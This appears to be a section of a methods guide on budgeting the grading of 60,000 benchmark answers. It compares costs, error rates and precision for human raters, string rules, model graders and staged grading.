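Companies charge for their models by the token, with separate prices for input and output. The table uses the standard prices in Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, as of late 2026. The last three columns give the cost of grading all 60,000 answers once.

| Grader | Input / output price per million tokens | Text only | With image | With image and reasoning |
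|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $12 | $20 | $50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 / $3.75 | $90 | $149 | $374 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $240 | $396 | $996 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $960 | $1,584 | $3,984 |

These figures rest on four assumptions:

- The instructions, worked examples, question, references and answer take 1,000 input tokens.
- A short justification and a verdict take 200 output tokens.
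- An image takes 1,300 input tokens.
- Reasoning before the verdict takes another 1,000 output tokens, which the companies bill at the output price.

The image figure is for a picture of 1024 × 1024 pixels, which OpenAI's *image cost calculator* counts as 1,229 tokens. Anthropic divides the width and height by 28, rounds both results up and multiplies them, which gives 37 × 37 = 1,369 tokens. By the same formula, a photograph of 640 × 480 pixels takes 414 tokens, while a detailed scan can take up to 4,784 on models that accept high resolution. At $2 per million tokens, 60,000 images would cost about $50 at the smaller size and $574 at the larger one. Shrinking a scan saves money but may make small print illegible.

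Token counts also differ between companies, and between models from the same company. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Pricing*, Claude models from 4.7 on split text into about 30% more tokens than their predecessors. Prices change too. Gemini 3.8 Flash will double in price on January 1, 2027, when its introductory price ends.

A builder who can wait for the results pays less. Anthropic and Google charge half price for batches, and OpenAI takes 40% off background requests if it has eight hours to complete them. Sending related requests together also lowers the cost, because the 20 answers to one question share an image and a set of instructions. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, which costs the same as GPT-6.2 Sol, Anthropic charges a twentieth of the input price for material that a recent request has stored. If 2,200 of the 2,300 input tokens are the same for all 20 answers, the cost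 of grading with the image but without reasoning falls from $396 to about $161.

Cost used to be a stronger argument against model graders. Zhang and colleagues gave it as one reason for preferring multiple choice, and Mañas and colleagues used only eight worked examples and no image descriptions, partly to keep prompts short. Today, 500 more tokens of examples in every prompt would raise the GPT-6.2 Sol bill by $60. Zhang and colleagues also objected that a new version of a grader can shift every score. That is still true, but regrading all the saved answers with the new version is now affordable.

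Price alone doesn't show which model grades well. A builder can test two or three models on the same few hundred human-checked answers for a few dollars and choose the cheapest one that is accurate enough.

### The budget for 60,000 answers

Having three raters judge each of the 60,000 answers takes 1,500 hours and costs $22,500. Grading them with the text-only version of GPT-6.2 Sol costs $240. A string rule costs almost nothing to run. Ye and colleagues' program repaired and rescored answers at a speed that would get through 60,000 in about 16 seconds.

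But the cheap methods depend on a good key, and someone has to check their verdicts. The next table adds the cost of ten reference answers per question, the audit by two people, and a check by three raters of 300 answers from each model. The text-only grader is GPT-6.2 Sol without reasoning, and the image-viewing grader is the same model with reasoning.

| | Three raters | String rule | Text-only grader | Image-viewing grader |
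|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | – | $3,750 | $3,750 | $3,750 |
| Key audit | – | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Grading | $22,500 | about $0 | $240 | $996 |
| Human check | – | $2,250 | $2,250 | $2,250 |
| Total | $22,500 | $7,500 | $7,740 | $8,496 |

The automated methods cost about a third as much as the raters, and nearly all of that money pays for human work. Calls to the text-only grader make up only 3% of that method's total cost. Replacing the grader with Claude Haiku 5.5 would save $228, enough to have people check about 30 more answers from each model, but the saving isn't worthwhile if the cheaper model makes noticeably more mistakes.

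The totals depend on how long a verdict takes. If raters needed only 15 seconds, full human grading would cost $11,250. For long answers that take two minutes each to grade, it would cost $90,000, and the human check would rise to $9,000.

Having people grade fewer answers also makes the score less precise. Suppose a model's true score is 70% and the raters make no mistakes. With human verdicts on all 3,000 answers, the standard error is 0.8 points. With verdicts on 300, it is 2.6 points, or 1.7 if the builder uses prediction-powered inference to combine them with verdicts from a model grader that correlate with people's at 0.8. Either way, 300 human verdicts are enough to separate strong models from weak ones but not to confirm a two-point lead.

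The checks can also be spread unevenly. The same $2,250 would pay for 1,000 checked answers from each of the five leading models and about 65 from each of the other 15. The standard error for the leaders would fall to about 1.1 points, but the other models' error rates would be quite uncertain.

### Smaller test sets and fewer raters

The simplest way to save money is to ask fewer questions. *VHELM* avoided human grading to keep its runs cheap and fast, and drew at most 1,000 random items for each scenario. One run of its 22 models still used 915,000 items, with 51.6 million input tokens and 9.4 million output tokens of text. At 1,300 tokens each, the images would add about 1.2 billion tokens, 23 times the input text.

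Cutting the example benchmark from 3,000 questions to 1,000 reduces the cost of human grading to $7,500 and the cost of the key and its audit to $1,750. It also raises the standard error at a score of 70% from 0.8 to 1.4 points. Choosing the 1,000 questions at random adds this noise but no bias. Keeping the questions on which a few current models differ most may exaggerate the gaps between those models and work less well for later ones. Keeping only the hardest questions raises the share of questions with errors in the key, as Guo found.

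A builder with $7,500 for ratings could instead keep all 3,000 questions and hire one rater per answer. Suppose each rater correctly judges 80% of good answers and 80% of bad ones, and raters' mistakes are independent. After correction for these known error rates, the standard error at a true score of 70% is 1.5 points with one rater on 3,000 questions and 1.9 points with three raters on 1,000. If the questions and images already exist, the larger set is the better choice for scores and rankings. Three raters are still better than one for deciding whether a particular answer is right.

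Grading identical answers only once also saves money. When 20 models answer "What color is the bus?", many will write the same word. If standardizing capitals and punctuation leaves an average of six different answers per question, people judge 18,000 answers instead of 60,000, and the bill falls from $22,500 to $6,750. Models that give the same answer get the same verdict, but a wrong verdict then affects all of them, so mistakes average out less than with separate ratings. This method also saves very little on long answers, which are seldom identical.

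### Grading in stages

In staged grading, a cheap method grades the easy answers and a more expensive one grades the rest, as in MInfoVisQA. If a string rule accepts 60% of the 60,000 answers, a model grader judges only the other 24,000. This reduces the cost of text-only grading with GPT-6.2 Sol from $240 to $96, but the $144 saved is too little to matter in a budget of nearly $8,000. When Claude Fable 5.2 grades with the image and reasoning, the saving is about $2,400.

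The order of the stages makes the grading more lenient, because an answer needs to pass only one of them. If the two stages make their mistakes independently, then

combined sensitivity = 1 − (1 − rule's sensitivity) × (1 − grader's sensitivity)

combined specificity = rule's specificity × grader's specificity.

Suppose the rule passes 75% of correct answers and rejects 98% of wrong ones, while the grader passes 93% and rejects 90%. If an answer passes when either accepts it, and their mistakes are independent, together they pass 98% of correct answers but reject only 88% of wrong ones. In practice their mistakes overlap, so the combined results will be closer to the grader's alone. If the grader accepts everything the rule accepts, the two sets of verdicts are the same.

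How many wrong answers the first stage accepts depends on its rule. Answers that exact matching scored highly but the raters rejected made up only 1.7% of LAVE's test set, and Mañas and colleagues attribute some of these to noise in the human judgments. A substring rule would accept many more wrong answers. Using two stages can also favor some models over others. The strict rule grades most answers from a model that writes single words, while the grader handles most answers from a model that writes sentences, so a lenient grader helps the model that writes sentences more.

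People can do the last stage. Ye and colleagues' two graders disagreed on 10.5% of the answers that the official rules had rejected. At the same rate of disagreement here, people would have to judge about 2,500 of the 24,000 answers. With three raters, this would cost $945. That estimate optimistically assumes that disputed answers take no longer to judge than others.

Sending people only the disputed answers leaves the graders' shared mistakes untouched. If both graders wrongly accept the same 1,200 answers, nobody looks at them. The disputed answers also say nothing about the error rate elsewhere, because they are the hardest cases. The builder therefore needs a random sample from each of the other groups as well. For one model, the results might be:

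| Group | Share of the model's answers | Share that people accept |
|---|---|---|
| Rule accepted | 60% | 98% |
| Both graders agreed | 36% | 28% |
| Graders disagreed | 4% | 50% |

The estimated score is 0.60 × 0.98 + 0.36 × 0.28 + 0.04 × 0.50 = 70.9%. Grading 50 answers from each of the first two groups for all 20 models would cost $750.

### Choosing a method

Errors that affect all models equally distort absolute scores but not rankings, so anyone building a benchmark to report absolute scores should spend more on the answer key and on measuring the grader's error rates. In error diagnosis, developers study a model's mistakes to decide what to improve. They need correct verdicts on individual answers, but only on those the grader rejected. If a model scores 90% on 3,000 questions, one person can review all 300 rejected answers with their images, at a minute each, for $75.

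| Answer type | Purpose | Grading method | Checks it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no or multiple choice | Ranking | Program that extracts the option and compares it with the key | Unreadable replies per model, rotated options, label format, balance of errors between "yes" and "no" in the key |
| Yes/no or multiple choice | Absolute score | Same program | Full key audit, blind test, correction for guessing |
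| Yes/no or multiple choice | Error diagnosis | Same program, then a person reviews the wrong answers | Model's explanation compared with the image, ambiguous questions |
| Word, phrase or number | Ranking | String rule with one strict prompt, then a text-only grader for rejected answers | Answer length per model, sample of accepted and rejected answers from each model |
| Word, phrase or number | Absolute score | String rule, then a text-only grader, with scores corrected from human verdicts | Full key audit, human-checked sample for each model |
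| Word, phrase or number | Error diagnosis | String rule and text-only grader, then a person reviews the rejected answers | Image in view during the review, missing reference answers |
| Long answer with checkable content | Ranking | Model grader with criteria for each question | Human-checked sample for each model, length bias, second grader from another company |
| Long answer with checkable content | Absolute score | Same grader, with its version and prompt fixed and scores corrected from human verdicts | Test of the criteria, human or expert sample for each model, planted errors |
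| Long answer with checkable content | Error diagnosis | Separate verdict on each criterion, then review by a person or expert | Invented details that no criterion covers |
| Matter of taste | Ranking | People compare two answers | Shuffled order, effect of length and style, separate results by language |
| Matter of taste | Absolute score | Average of several people's ratings on a described scale | Agreement between raters, differences in strictness, who the raters are |
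| Matter of taste | Error diagnosis | People explain their ratings | Mix of raters, separation of factual mistakes from preferences |
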